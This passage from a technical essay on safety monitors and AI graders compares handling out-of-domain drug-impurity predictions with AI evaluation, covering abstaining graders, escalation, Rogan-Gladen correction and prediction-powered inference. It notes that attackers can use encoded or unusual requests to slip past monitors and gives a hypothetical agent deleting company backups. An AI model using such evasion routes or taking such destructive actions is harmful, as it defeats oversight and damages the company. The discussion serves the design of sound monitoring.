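When a check places a case outside the domain, someone still has to decide what to do with it. Drug companies make this decision routinely. Making a medicine leaves traces of other chemicals in it, and a few of these may cause mutations. ICH M7, the international guideline on such impurities, lets companies start with computer predictions instead of an Ames test. (ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common rules for medicines.)

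### Two models and an expert

The company runs a rule-based model and a statistical one on the impurity, then assigns it to one of five classes. Classes 1 and 2 are for known mutagens. Class 3 is for impurities with a structural alert and no test data. The company has to test each of these or keep it below a strict limit, which is 1.5 micrograms a day for a medicine that people take for more than ten years. Class 4 is for impurities that share their alert with the drug itself, if the drug has tested negative. Class 5 is for impurities with no alert, or with enough data to show that the alert is harmless.

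If both models give a negative prediction and the impurity is inside both domains, it normally goes into class 5. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), published by the European Medicines Agency, explains that a company can't do this automatically if either model returns an out-of-domain result. An expert has to review the impurity first, using one or more of these methods:

- comparing it with similar chemicals that have Ames test results
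- looking for parts of the structure that could react with DNA
- running another validated model of the same type, with a domain that includes the impurity.

If the company does run an Ames test, the result overrules the predictions.

*Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) illustrates such reviews with examples of drug impurities. One impurity went into class 5 because it differed from the drug only by an extra, unreactive hydroxyl group, and the drug had tested negative. Another was outside the domain of one statistical model. A second statistical model gave an unclear result and flagged an oxime, a possibly reactive group. The most closely related compounds with that group were mutagens, so this impurity went into class 3.

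A reviewer can sometimes bring an impurity back into the domain. Chemists often attach a protecting group to a molecule to stop part of it from reacting. If this group is the only unfamiliar feature, the reviewer can remove it and run the model on the rest of the structure. A safety team could similarly decode or translate an unfamiliar conversation before running its monitor, but it would first have to test the monitor on such text.

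### Inside, outside and in between

OECD distinguishes three situations in its guidance on individual predictions:

| Position of the substance | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Clearly inside the domain, and no known limitation of the model applies | Goes on to assess the reliability of the prediction |
| Clearly outside, or a known limitation applies | Disregards the prediction, unless there is a good reason to use it |
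| In between, for example near the boundary | Decides mainly on the evidence that this prediction is reliable |

One good reason to use a prediction from outside the domain is that nobody can do the experiment but the regulator still needs a number. When the choice is less clear, the assessor can check how well the model predicts similar substances with known results. New data on such substances can make a prediction more credible even when the substance is formally outside the domain, because the developer may have set the boundary before the data existed.

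The company's malware monitor could follow the same rules. It has only been tested in English and French, so a Swahili conversation is clearly outside its domain, and the company should disregard a "safe" verdict on it. If all the long test cases were in English, a very long French conversation is borderline, and a reviewer could look at how the monitor did on the most similar labelled conversations.

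### Mutagens among out-of-domain chemicals

Amberg and colleagues measured how often out-of-domain chemicals turn out to be mutagens. Companies ran the usual models on 15,886 of their own chemicals, most of which had played no part in building the models. All had Ames test results, and 17.25% were mutagenic. The table shows the main combinations, where "indeterminate" means that the chemical was inside the domain but the evidence conflicted:

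| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Mutagenic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |
| Negative | Positive | 499 | 37.5% |
| Positive | Negative | 353 | 24.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Out of domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% |
| Out of domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
| Indeterminate | Negative | 668 | 23.2% |

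About a quarter of the chemicals were outside the domain of at least one model. When neither model raised any concern about such a chemical, it was mutagenic 11.8% of the time. That is higher than the 8.1% for two clear negatives, and the groups are too large for the difference to be chance, but it is well below the average for the whole collection. (One passage in the paper gives 11.3% for chemicals with an out-of-domain result and a negative one.)

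Conflicting evidence was a worse sign than missing evidence. When the rule-based model gave a negative result, there were twice as many mutagens among compounds with an indeterminate result from the statistical model as among those with an out-of-domain result.

The statistical model's probabilities also remained informative outside its domain. Among chemicals with a negative rule-based prediction, it gave 1,415 a probability of mutagenicity below 0.2, and 8.8% of these were mutagens, almost the same rate as when both predictions were clearly negative. It gave another 339 a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and 17.1% of those were mutagens. Treating every prediction outside the domain as a coin toss, as Hosni and colleagues suggested for simplicity, would discard this information.

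Even two clear negative predictions can both be wrong. About 650 mutagens, nearly a quarter of those in the collection, received two clear negatives, though errors in the Ames test may account for some of these. The collection also isn't a random sample of impurities, because companies have generally tested only those in class 3.

### What companies and the FDA did

In new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% of impurities had an out-of-domain result. According to figures that Amberg and colleagues cite, companies used expert knowledge for 70% of these impurities, tested or controlled 21%, ran another model on 6% and did nothing further about 3%.

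Between May 2016 and April 2017, the FDA assessed 519 impurities with software from three suppliers and recorded how often expert review changed a result. The experts agreed with the models' combined result 87% of the time. They changed 2.1% of the negative results to positive and 4.2% of the positive results to negative. Of the indeterminate results, they changed 61% to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% unresolved.

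The Committee on Mutagenicity, which advises the British government, also recommends expert review. Its *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026) warns that treating every out-of-domain result as positive could cause unnecessary costs and delays, and cites a study in which experts overturned 75% of such results. But that rate doesn't show that the experts were right.

A small exercise provides some evidence that expert review can improve on unclear model predictions. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, reviewed 17 chemicals that workshop organisers had chosen because they expected the predictions to be unclear. Two (Q)SAR models, used together, classified five chemicals correctly and nine incorrectly, and gave no clear answer on three. After review, the experts were right about 11, wrong about five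 and undecided on one. The number of mutagens wrongly cleared fell only from three to two. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers worked for the organisation that makes both models.

### When unfamiliarity should raise an alarm

For impurities, an out-of-domain result mostly means information is missing. EMA considers an impurity with such a result unlikely to be mutagenic because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA, and the 11.8% in Amberg's data is consistent with this.

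Some AI monitors instead treat unfamiliarity as evidence of harm. In the MOOD benchmark, the monitor with both novelty detectors flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations.

There are good reasons to be more suspicious of unfamiliar conversations than of unfamiliar chemicals. Nobody knows which features make a conversation harmful as reliably as chemists know which features make a chemical react with DNA. Unlike chemical impurities, conversations can also be unfamiliar by design, because attackers choose strange forms, such as requests in code, in the hope that the monitor won't recognise them.

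Whether to raise an alarm also depends on what the alarm does. Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a company's backups with a sequence of commands that is new to the monitor. Pausing the agent until someone looks takes a few minutes, and letting it continue could be disastrous, so novelty alone is reason to pause. But it would be unfair to suspend someone's account for writing in Swahili. The company running the monitor should instead treat its verdict on that conversation as missing and find another way to assess it.

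The company can also measure how much more often unfamiliar conversations are unsafe by having people label random samples of unfamiliar and familiar ones. If 12 of 300 unfamiliar conversations are unsafe (4%), compared with 1% of familiar ones, unfamiliarity is a useful reason to read a conversation, though 96% of the unfamiliar ones are harmless. Measuring each kind of unfamiliar material separately would be better, since the rates for encoded requests and new languages probably differ a lot. The company should repeat the measurement because attackers may change their methods.

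### Why a "safe" verdict needs wider coverage

When a rule-based model finds a structural alert, its positive prediction can be correct even if the rest of the molecule is unfamiliar. A negative prediction may mean only that no rule matched, and the OECD warns that a model may predict no effect because it doesn't cover some fragment of the molecule.

One chemical that Foster and colleagues reviewed illustrates the danger. It contained an *N*-fluoro-*N*-bis-sulfonamide, a group absent from the data behind both models. The rule-based model gave a negative prediction, with a note about the unfamiliar group, and the statistical model returned an out-of-domain result. The reviewers found no test data on similar chemicals, but they knew that chemists use this one to attach fluorine to other molecules, so it had to be reactive, and they put it in class 3. It was positive in the Ames test.

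Amberg's figures only partly support demanding wider coverage before accepting a negative. When the statistical model gave a clear prediction inside its domain, 53% of the chemicals with a rule-based positive and 9% of those with a rule-based negative were mutagens. When the statistical model was out of domain, these rates were 36% and 12%, so positive predictions became less reliable too. The stronger reason for the demand is that a false negative ends the investigation, while a false positive usually leads to an unnecessary test.

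The 9B guard model in MOOD flagged none of the insecure code, so its "safe" verdicts were no evidence that code was secure. If it had flagged any code, a reviewer could have checked that code. A company using a monitor could therefore send every flag to a reviewer, in any language or format, but close a case on a "safe" verdict only if it has tested the monitor on all the languages and formats in the conversation. A conversation with nine turns in English and one in an untested encoding would not meet this condition, because the encoded turn could contain a harmful request.

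If a flag leads to a penalty without review, an "unsafe" verdict needs the same coverage as a "safe" one, because nobody would catch a false alarm.

### Letting a grader abstain

Even inside its domain, a grader will have low confidence in some cases. Selective evaluation lets it abstain, returning no verdict when its confidence is below a threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version with a statistical guarantee. Its graders chose the better of two answers, and human choices served as the reference labels.

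The method needs a confidence score. Asking a model how confident it was and using the probability it gave to its verdict both worked badly. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model a few examples of people's past choices and asked it to predict the next one. They repeated this with up to five different sets of examples and averaged the probabilities. If the predictions conflicted, confidence was low. For GPT-4 Turbo on text summaries, this reduced the calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039.

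The next step is to choose the threshold, using cases that people have labelled. Suppose a team has 500 of these and wants the grader to agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it judges. It starts with a high threshold and lowers it in steps:

| Confidence threshold | Cases above it | Disagreements | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 (3%) | 6.6% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 (6%) | 8.8% |
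| 0.75 | 300 | 27 (9%) | 11.5% |

The last column is a 90% upper confidence limit, which allows for luck in the sample. At 0.75, the observed rate of disagreement is below 10% but the upper limit isn't, so the team stops and uses 0.85. The grader would then judge about 40% of cases and abstain on the rest.

In general, if *λ* is the threshold and *α* the tolerated rate of disagreement, the method guarantees that

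$$P(\text{grader agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. In the example, *α* and *δ* are both 0.1. The team therefore accepts a 10% chance that its labelled sample was misleading and the threshold is too low.

### Passing hard cases to a stronger model

When an evaluator abstains, the case can go to a stronger model instead of a person. Jung and colleagues built a cascade in which a cheap model judges first, and a stronger one judges only the cases on which the first abstains. They set each model's threshold using the labelled cases on which the earlier models had abstained. With three models, each threshold gets a third of *δ*, which keeps the chance that any threshold is bad within *δ*.

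They tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on text summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Cases judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold set without allowing for luck | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

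The guarantee held about as often as promised, but the cascade left 44% of the summaries without a verdict. On chatbot answers with a target of 80%, a similar cascade judged 77.6% of cases at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for all of them. It used only one set of examples to measure confidence. With five sets and a target of 85%, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every case.

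The cases on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of human raters agreed with the majority about these cases, compared with 90.2% for the cases the cascade judged. A team's reviewers are therefore likely to disagree more on escalated cases than on ordinary ones.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns overall agreement, so when unsafe cases are rare, a grader that confidently labels everything safe could meet the target without catching any of them.

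A team can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for "safe" verdicts, with a much lower tolerated error rate, but this takes a lot of labels. To be 90% confident that at most 1 in 1,000 accepted "safe" verdicts is wrong, people would have to check about 2,300 of them without finding an error.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability. Jung and colleagues tested a modest departure by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The cascade still met its 85% target in 91.0% of splits, though it judged 55.4% of cases instead of 63.2%. This result is encouraging for ordinary changes of model, but it is little evidence about attacks. The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did little better than chance on adversarial answers, and an attacker can search for answers that a grader confidently misjudges.

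A new model can make a grader's calibration unreliable even if users' prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a new model may write in a style that interacts with the grader's biases, and recommends checking the calibration for each model and recalibrating if the check fails. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one calibration set for several models can substantially distort the results, especially comparisons between models.

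### Newer methods

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce abstentions or make the confidence score more reliable. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that agreement with people does not always rise with Jung's confidence score. They trained a small neural network to rank cases by how likely the grader is to agree with people, and with this ranking graders met their targets more often. A poor ranking shouldn't invalidate the original guarantee if the team fixes the list of thresholds in advance, because the search stops at the first threshold that fails. But a poor ranking can make the search stop too early, so the grader abstains more than necessary.

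*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses the tendency of graders to favour whichever answer comes first. The grader compares the answers in both orders and the method averages the probabilities, so confidence is low when the verdict changes with the order. To set the confidence threshold, the method adds 1 − *α* for each wrong verdict above the threshold and subtracts *α* for each correct one, and the total must be −1 or lower. If *α* is 0.1 and 100 labelled cases are above the threshold, the grader can get nine wrong (8.1 − 9.1 = −1) but not ten.

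With this 10% limit, Llama 3.1 70B judged 54% of the cases in one benchmark and 94% in another, with an error rate just under 10% in both. When it judged every case, its error rates were 24.5% and 13.4%. The guarantee is weaker than Jung's because it holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. The method also needs the grader's internal probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

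*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an uncertain grader retrieve more information and judge again before it abstains, much as a toxicologist looks up similar chemicals. This method judged more cases than one that abstains straight away, and its error rate stayed within the target in every test. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee to choosing the best of several answers. The grader first makes a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then picks one or abstains.

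Most of this work is about which answer people prefer. Badshah and colleagues list judging single answers as future work, so a team would have to adapt and test their method before using it for safe-or-unsafe labels.

### A budget for human review

Every escalated case takes someone's time. If a company evaluates 10,000 cases and escalates 15% of them, reading those 1,500 cases at five minutes each would take 125 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for one person.

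A stronger model can reduce this, but the company also needs to check some of the cases that nobody escalated. Of the 1,500 escalated cases, suppose 300 are clearly outside the domain and 1,200 are in between, and a stronger model settles 700 of the 1,200:

| Cases | Number | Cases that people read | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Settled by the first evaluator | 8,500 | 300 | 25 |
| Settled by the stronger model | 700 | 100 | 8 |
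| In between and still unsettled | 500 | 500 | 42 |
| Clearly outside the domain | 300 | 300 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,200 | 100 |

This plan takes 25 fewer hours than reading every escalated case, and it includes 400 checks on verdicts that people wouldn't otherwise see. The 100 checks on the stronger model are important because it may share the first evaluator's errors. For the same reason, the Committee on Mutagenicity recommends expert review even after a company runs an additional model. The 800 unsettled and out-of-domain cases are harder to judge, and having two people read each one would raise the total to about 167 hours.

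If the company has only 60 hours to read cases, it should start with those in which a miss would do the most harm, and it shouldn't count the unread ones as safe. A drug company that doesn't want to test whether an impurity is a mutagen can instead keep it below the limit for mutagens. An AI company could similarly restrict what its system does in untested conditions, for example by turning off tool use in languages that its monitor doesn't cover.

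## Correcting overall results with a sample of human labels

Many safety decisions depend on a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful, and don't require a correct verdict on each answer. A grader that makes mistakes can still help estimate a rate if people label a sample of the answers and the team uses their labels to correct the grader's overall result.

Results need some correction even when the grader usually agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with people on 95% of answers can overstate or understate a rate by up to 5 percentage points. The error can go in opposite directions for two models, so the raw rates could rank them wrongly even if the true rates were almost 10 points apart.

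### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works equally well for graders. Let *θ* be the true share of harmful answers and *p* the share that the grader flags. The flags consist of harmful answers that the grader catches and safe answers that it flags by mistake:

$$p = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta)$$

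Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of 10,000 answers as harmful. The corrected estimate of the harmful rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. That means about 933 harmful answers, of which the grader flagged 747, along with 453 harmless ones. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did for jailbreaks, would give only 7.5%, because it leaves out the harmful answers the grader missed.

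This grader's false alarms and misses balance when 20% of answers are harmful. The raw flagged rate overstates the share of harmful answers when the true share is below 20% and understates it when the true share is higher.

### When the error rates change

Suppose the company measured those error rates on ordinary answers, but the 10,000 answers come from a new model that writes differently. If the grader's specificity on the new answers is actually 90%, the same 12% flagged rate implies that 0.02/0.70, or 2.9%, of them are harmful. The company would report more than three times the true rate. At a specificity of 88%, false alarms would account for every flag, and below 88%, the formula gives a negative rate.

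So a correction that works inside the grader's domain can fail badly outside it, and the flagged rate can't be used to detect the failure because it is 12% in every case. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter less when most answers are safe. If sensitivity were 75% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 9.3% to 10%.

Sensitivity matters more when harmful answers are common, and it can vary a lot between subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used 600 human labels to check an automated evaluator of jailbreaks. The evaluator agreed with people on 89% of the answers, but it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. If it flagged 40% of answers in both fields, with a false positive rate of 3%, the corrected rates would be 58% in biology and 43% in cybersecurity. Using one pooled sensitivity would hide this difference. *Robust LLM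 Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers.

A grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both results with a single set of error rates increased the error, giving an estimate that Gemma was 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points lower.

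This happened because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. When that number is small, a slight mistake in the error rates causes a large one in the result. Checking that the number is similar for both models doesn't fully prevent this. On mathematics questions, the difference between the models' numbers was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still gave a gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

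Teams are often tempted to reuse error rates because labels are expensive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from peer reviews, then used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Some of the pairs in the larger set compared two human reviewers, which none of the labelled pairs did. The paper assumes that the error rates carry over, which it calls plausible but untested, and most uses of this correction rest on the same kind of assumption.

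### The uncertainty in the error rates

Even if the error rates haven't changed, the company only has estimates of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. If the grader judges *n* answers, and people have labelled *m<sub>h</sub>* harmful and *m<sub>s</sub>* safe ones to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

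$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_h} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_s}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

With 100 harmful and 200 safe labelled answers, the 95% interval around the 9.3% estimate runs from about 5% to 13%. An interval based on the 10,000 verdicts alone would run from 11.4% to 12.6%, which looks very precise but misses the true rate. Running the evaluator on another 100,000 answers would hardly narrow the wider interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled set.

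About 90% of the variance in this example comes from specificity, since most answers are safe and a small error in the false positive rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labeling unequal numbers of safe and harmful answers, which by their rule means nearly four safe answers for every harmful one here. With 300 labels, this narrows the margin of error from ±4.4 points for an even split to ±3.7.

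People could instead label 300 random answers and ignore the grader. They would find about 28 harmful ones, and the margin of error would be ±3.3 points. That is narrower than the correction achieves with any split of 300 labels, so using the grader's 10,000 verdicts would not improve the estimate.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real graders. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than correcting any of the graders' results, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone.

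### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets more out of the same labels. The team averages the grader's verdicts on all *N* cases, counting a flag as 1, and then adds the average difference between the human label and the verdict on a random sample of *m* cases:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all cases}} \text{verdict} \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{labelled cases}} (\text{label} - \text{verdict})$$

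Suppose people label 300 random answers out of the 10,000, with these results:

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader flags | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Grader doesn't flag | 6 | 258 | 264 |
| Total | 28 | 272 | 300 |

The grader flagged 36 answers and people found 28 harmful, so the grader overstated the rate by 8/300, or 2.7 points. Subtracting this from 12% gives 9.3%, without using sensitivity or specificity.

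The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the grader is, because the sample is random. On average, the grader flags the same share of the sample as of the full set, so its verdicts cancel out and the average human label remains. If the grader flagged every answer, the formula would return the human estimate. If it flagged each answer with 50% probability, the estimate would still be right on average, but the added noise would double the margin of error from ±3.3 points to ±6.6.

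A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight *λ*:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \text{average label} + \lambda\,(\text{average verdict on all cases} - \text{average verdict on labelled cases})$$

With *λ* = 0 the grader has no influence, and with *λ* = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. If *ρ* is the correlation between them and the number of graded cases is unlimited, each human label is worth as much as

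$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without the grader. A correlation of 0.3 makes 100 labels worth 110, a correlation of 0.7 makes them worth 196, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth 526.

The gain is smaller with fewer graded cases. In simulations for *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 500 human labels and 1,000 graded cases gave about the same precision as 1,100 human labels alone when the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.9 with human labels. With unlimited graded cases, the same 500 labels would have matched about 2,600. At a correlation of 0.1, the grader added almost nothing.

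In the running example the correlation is 0.67. The methods compare as follows, each with 300 random labels:

| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±3.7 points |
| Human labels only | ±3.3 points |
| PPI | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, provided that the labelled cases are a random sample of the population whose rate the team wants to know.

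### Old labels and new material

A team that reuses old labels no longer meets this condition. The next table shows what happens if the company keeps its 300 labels and applies each correction to new material:

| What has changed | True rate | Flagged | Rogan-Gladen, old labels | PPI, old labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 9.3% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| More answers are harmful | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 17.3% |
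| Specificity is 90%, not 95% | 9.3% | 16.5% | 15.4% | 13.9% |

If only the base rate changes, Rogan-Gladen is still correct because it relies on sensitivity and specificity alone. PPI still subtracts 2.7 points, which is no longer the right amount. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason and describe it as robust to distribution shift, by which they mean a shift in the base rate. They acknowledge that the correction can fail if a change in style, length or prompts affects the grader, and the earlier evidence on stories, long inputs and new models suggests that this is common.

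New labels would correct the overall result in every case in the table. If people correctly label a random sample of the new material, the PPI estimate is unbiased even if that material is far outside the grader's domain. The company still couldn't trust the grader's verdict on any one answer, so it would need to handle cases outside the domain as described in the last section.

An unbiased method can still give a poor estimate from a particular sample. In the biology example, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points when the true gap was 4.8. The 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly missed the true value.

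### How many labels a grader can save

In "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", Dorner and colleagues prove that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it assesses, its verdicts can at best double the effective number of human labels. A team that needs 1,000 labels without the grader would still need at least 500 with it, however many answers the grader judges.

The proof assumes that each answer either passes or fails, that the team picks the answers to label uniformly at random, and that the team's method is unbiased. Here, "no more accurate" means that the grader agrees with the correct labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers pass.

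Dorner and colleagues first show that under these conditions no unbiased method has lower variance than PPI++, so the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − *ρ*²). They then find that the squared correlation *ρ*² can't exceed one half for such a grader.

For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader misjudges 10% of all answers. The most useful grader with that error rate makes only false alarms. It flags every harmful answer and an equal number of safe ones, so half its flags are wrong. The unflagged answers are all safe, but only people can determine what share of the flagged ones are harmful. Here *ρ*² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the grader. In general, if the grader's error rate equals the model's failure rate and every error is a false alarm, the gain is twice the share of answers that are actually safe, which is always less than two.

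Most graders also miss some harmful answers. If the grader in this example made as many misses as false alarms, each human label would provide only about as much information as 1.25 labels without the grader.

For quiz questions, the condition means that the grader knows fewer of the answers than the model does, which is plausible when the model is newer than the grader. In safety tests, the score is the share of answers that are safe, so the limit applies whenever the grader's error rate is at least as high as the model's rate of harmful answers. Well-trained models rarely give harmful answers, so even a grader far more capable than the model can meet this condition.

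The company's malware monitor is an extreme case. It is wrong about 1% of transcripts, while only 0.1% are bad, and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.24 with the truth. With PPI++, each human label in a random sample would therefore be worth about 1.06 labels used without the monitor, which reduces the labeling needed to estimate the rate of bad transcripts by only about 6%.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain from real verdicts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, it stayed below two for all six models. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The limit is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on these models, which are old.

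### When a grader can save more

The limit rises as the grader's error rate falls relative to the model's. If the grader makes half as many errors as the model, each label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. A grader is most likely to make fewer errors than the model when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Writing a program that exploits a security flaw takes skill, but a grader that can run the program in a test environment only needs to check whether it works. A grader may also have information that the model lacked, such as a reference answer, or its developers may have trained it on a large set of labels for one narrow task.

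A team can also avoid the limit by not picking answers uniformly at random. Suppose the company labels 100 flagged answers and 200 unflagged ones and finds 62 and 4 harmful answers. Weighting each group by its size gives

$$0.12\times\frac{62}{100} + 0.88\times\frac{4}{200} = 9.2\%$$

The margin of error is about ±2.1 points, smaller than for any method in the earlier table. These 300 labels give about the same precision as 740 random ones because the team uses more of them on flagged answers, where the correct label is hardest to predict.

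The same approach works with a grader's confidence scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the scores don't have to be well calibrated, because they only divide the answers into groups, and people then label a random sample from each group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with this approach and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

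However, the company can't use such a sample to measure sensitivity and specificity without reweighting it, because flagged answers make up a third of the sample but only 12% of the total. Without reweighting, these 300 labels give a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 84%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives a harmful rate of about −5%.

A more ambitious approach is to use earlier labels to choose each new case to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on previous results. Newer versions of PPI, including the paper's own, allow adaptive choices. A team that changes its sampling plan halfway through needs one of these versions, or its confidence intervals may be wrong.

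### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the rate of harmful answers is below an agreed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the Rogan-Gladen formula into a test for this. They assume the model is over the limit and certify it only if the flagged rate is surprisingly low under that assumption.

Suppose the company will release a model only if fewer than 15% of its answers to adversarial prompts are harmful. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would flag 0.80 × 15% + 0.05 × 85%, or 16.25%, of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. The test then subtracts a margin for chance and for the uncertainty in the evaluator's error rates. If those rates were estimated from the 28 harmful and 272 safe answers in the earlier sample, a margin of 2.7 percentage points keeps the risk of certifying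 a model at the limit to 5%. The flagged rate therefore has to be below 13.5%, and at 12% the model passes.

Fewer labels make the margin wider, so a lack of evidence counts against the model, which is sensible for safety. But the test assumes that the error rates from the labelled set apply to the new answers. If specificity is lower on the new answers, the company would probably fail a safe model, and if sensitivity is lower, it could pass an unsafe one.

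Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related answers. It was considerably better than human labels alone at recognising models below the limit when graders were accurate, but it could be worse when they were weak, and tests based on PPI usually did better still. They accept this loss of power because their test gives the grader's error rates, which help a team choose between graders. They describe the 5% risk as guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem includes error terms that vanish only as samples grow, and they warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare.

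### Very rare failures

All these methods work less well when failures are rare. The Rogan-Gladen correction then needs a very precise estimate of the false positive rate. For the company's monitor, it gives the correct failure rate of 0.1% if the false positive rate is estimated at 1.0%, but a negative number if it is estimated at 1.1%.

Low recall can also make the correction imprecise or impossible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader of customer transactions that detected only about a fifth of defects. When the grader flagged 10% of cases, the correction put the true rate between 29% and 56%, which the paper treats as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In another batch the grader flagged nothing, so no correction of the flagged rate could recover the true rate.

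Estimating a rare failure rate from human labels alone takes a very large sample. To estimate a rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value, people would have to label about 9,500 random answers, and for a rate of 0.1% about 96,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 answers per model typically contained no failures. That result is consistent with any rate up to about 0.15%, so it couldn't show whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

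The paper's solution is to make failures artificially more common, measure how often they occur, and use that to estimate the normal rate. A related method is to label answers from several versions between the normal model and a less safe variant, then extrapolate the trend to the normal model. Both methods need far fewer labels than direct sampling. But the trend may not hold for the normal model, and its failures are too rare to check this with a small sample.

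## Recording the domain and rechecking it as models change

An evaluator's error rates apply only to the version, policy and material that a team tested. Someone who uses the evaluator six months later needs to know what those were and whether any has changed. Toxicologists record similar information on standard forms.

### The OECD reporting formats

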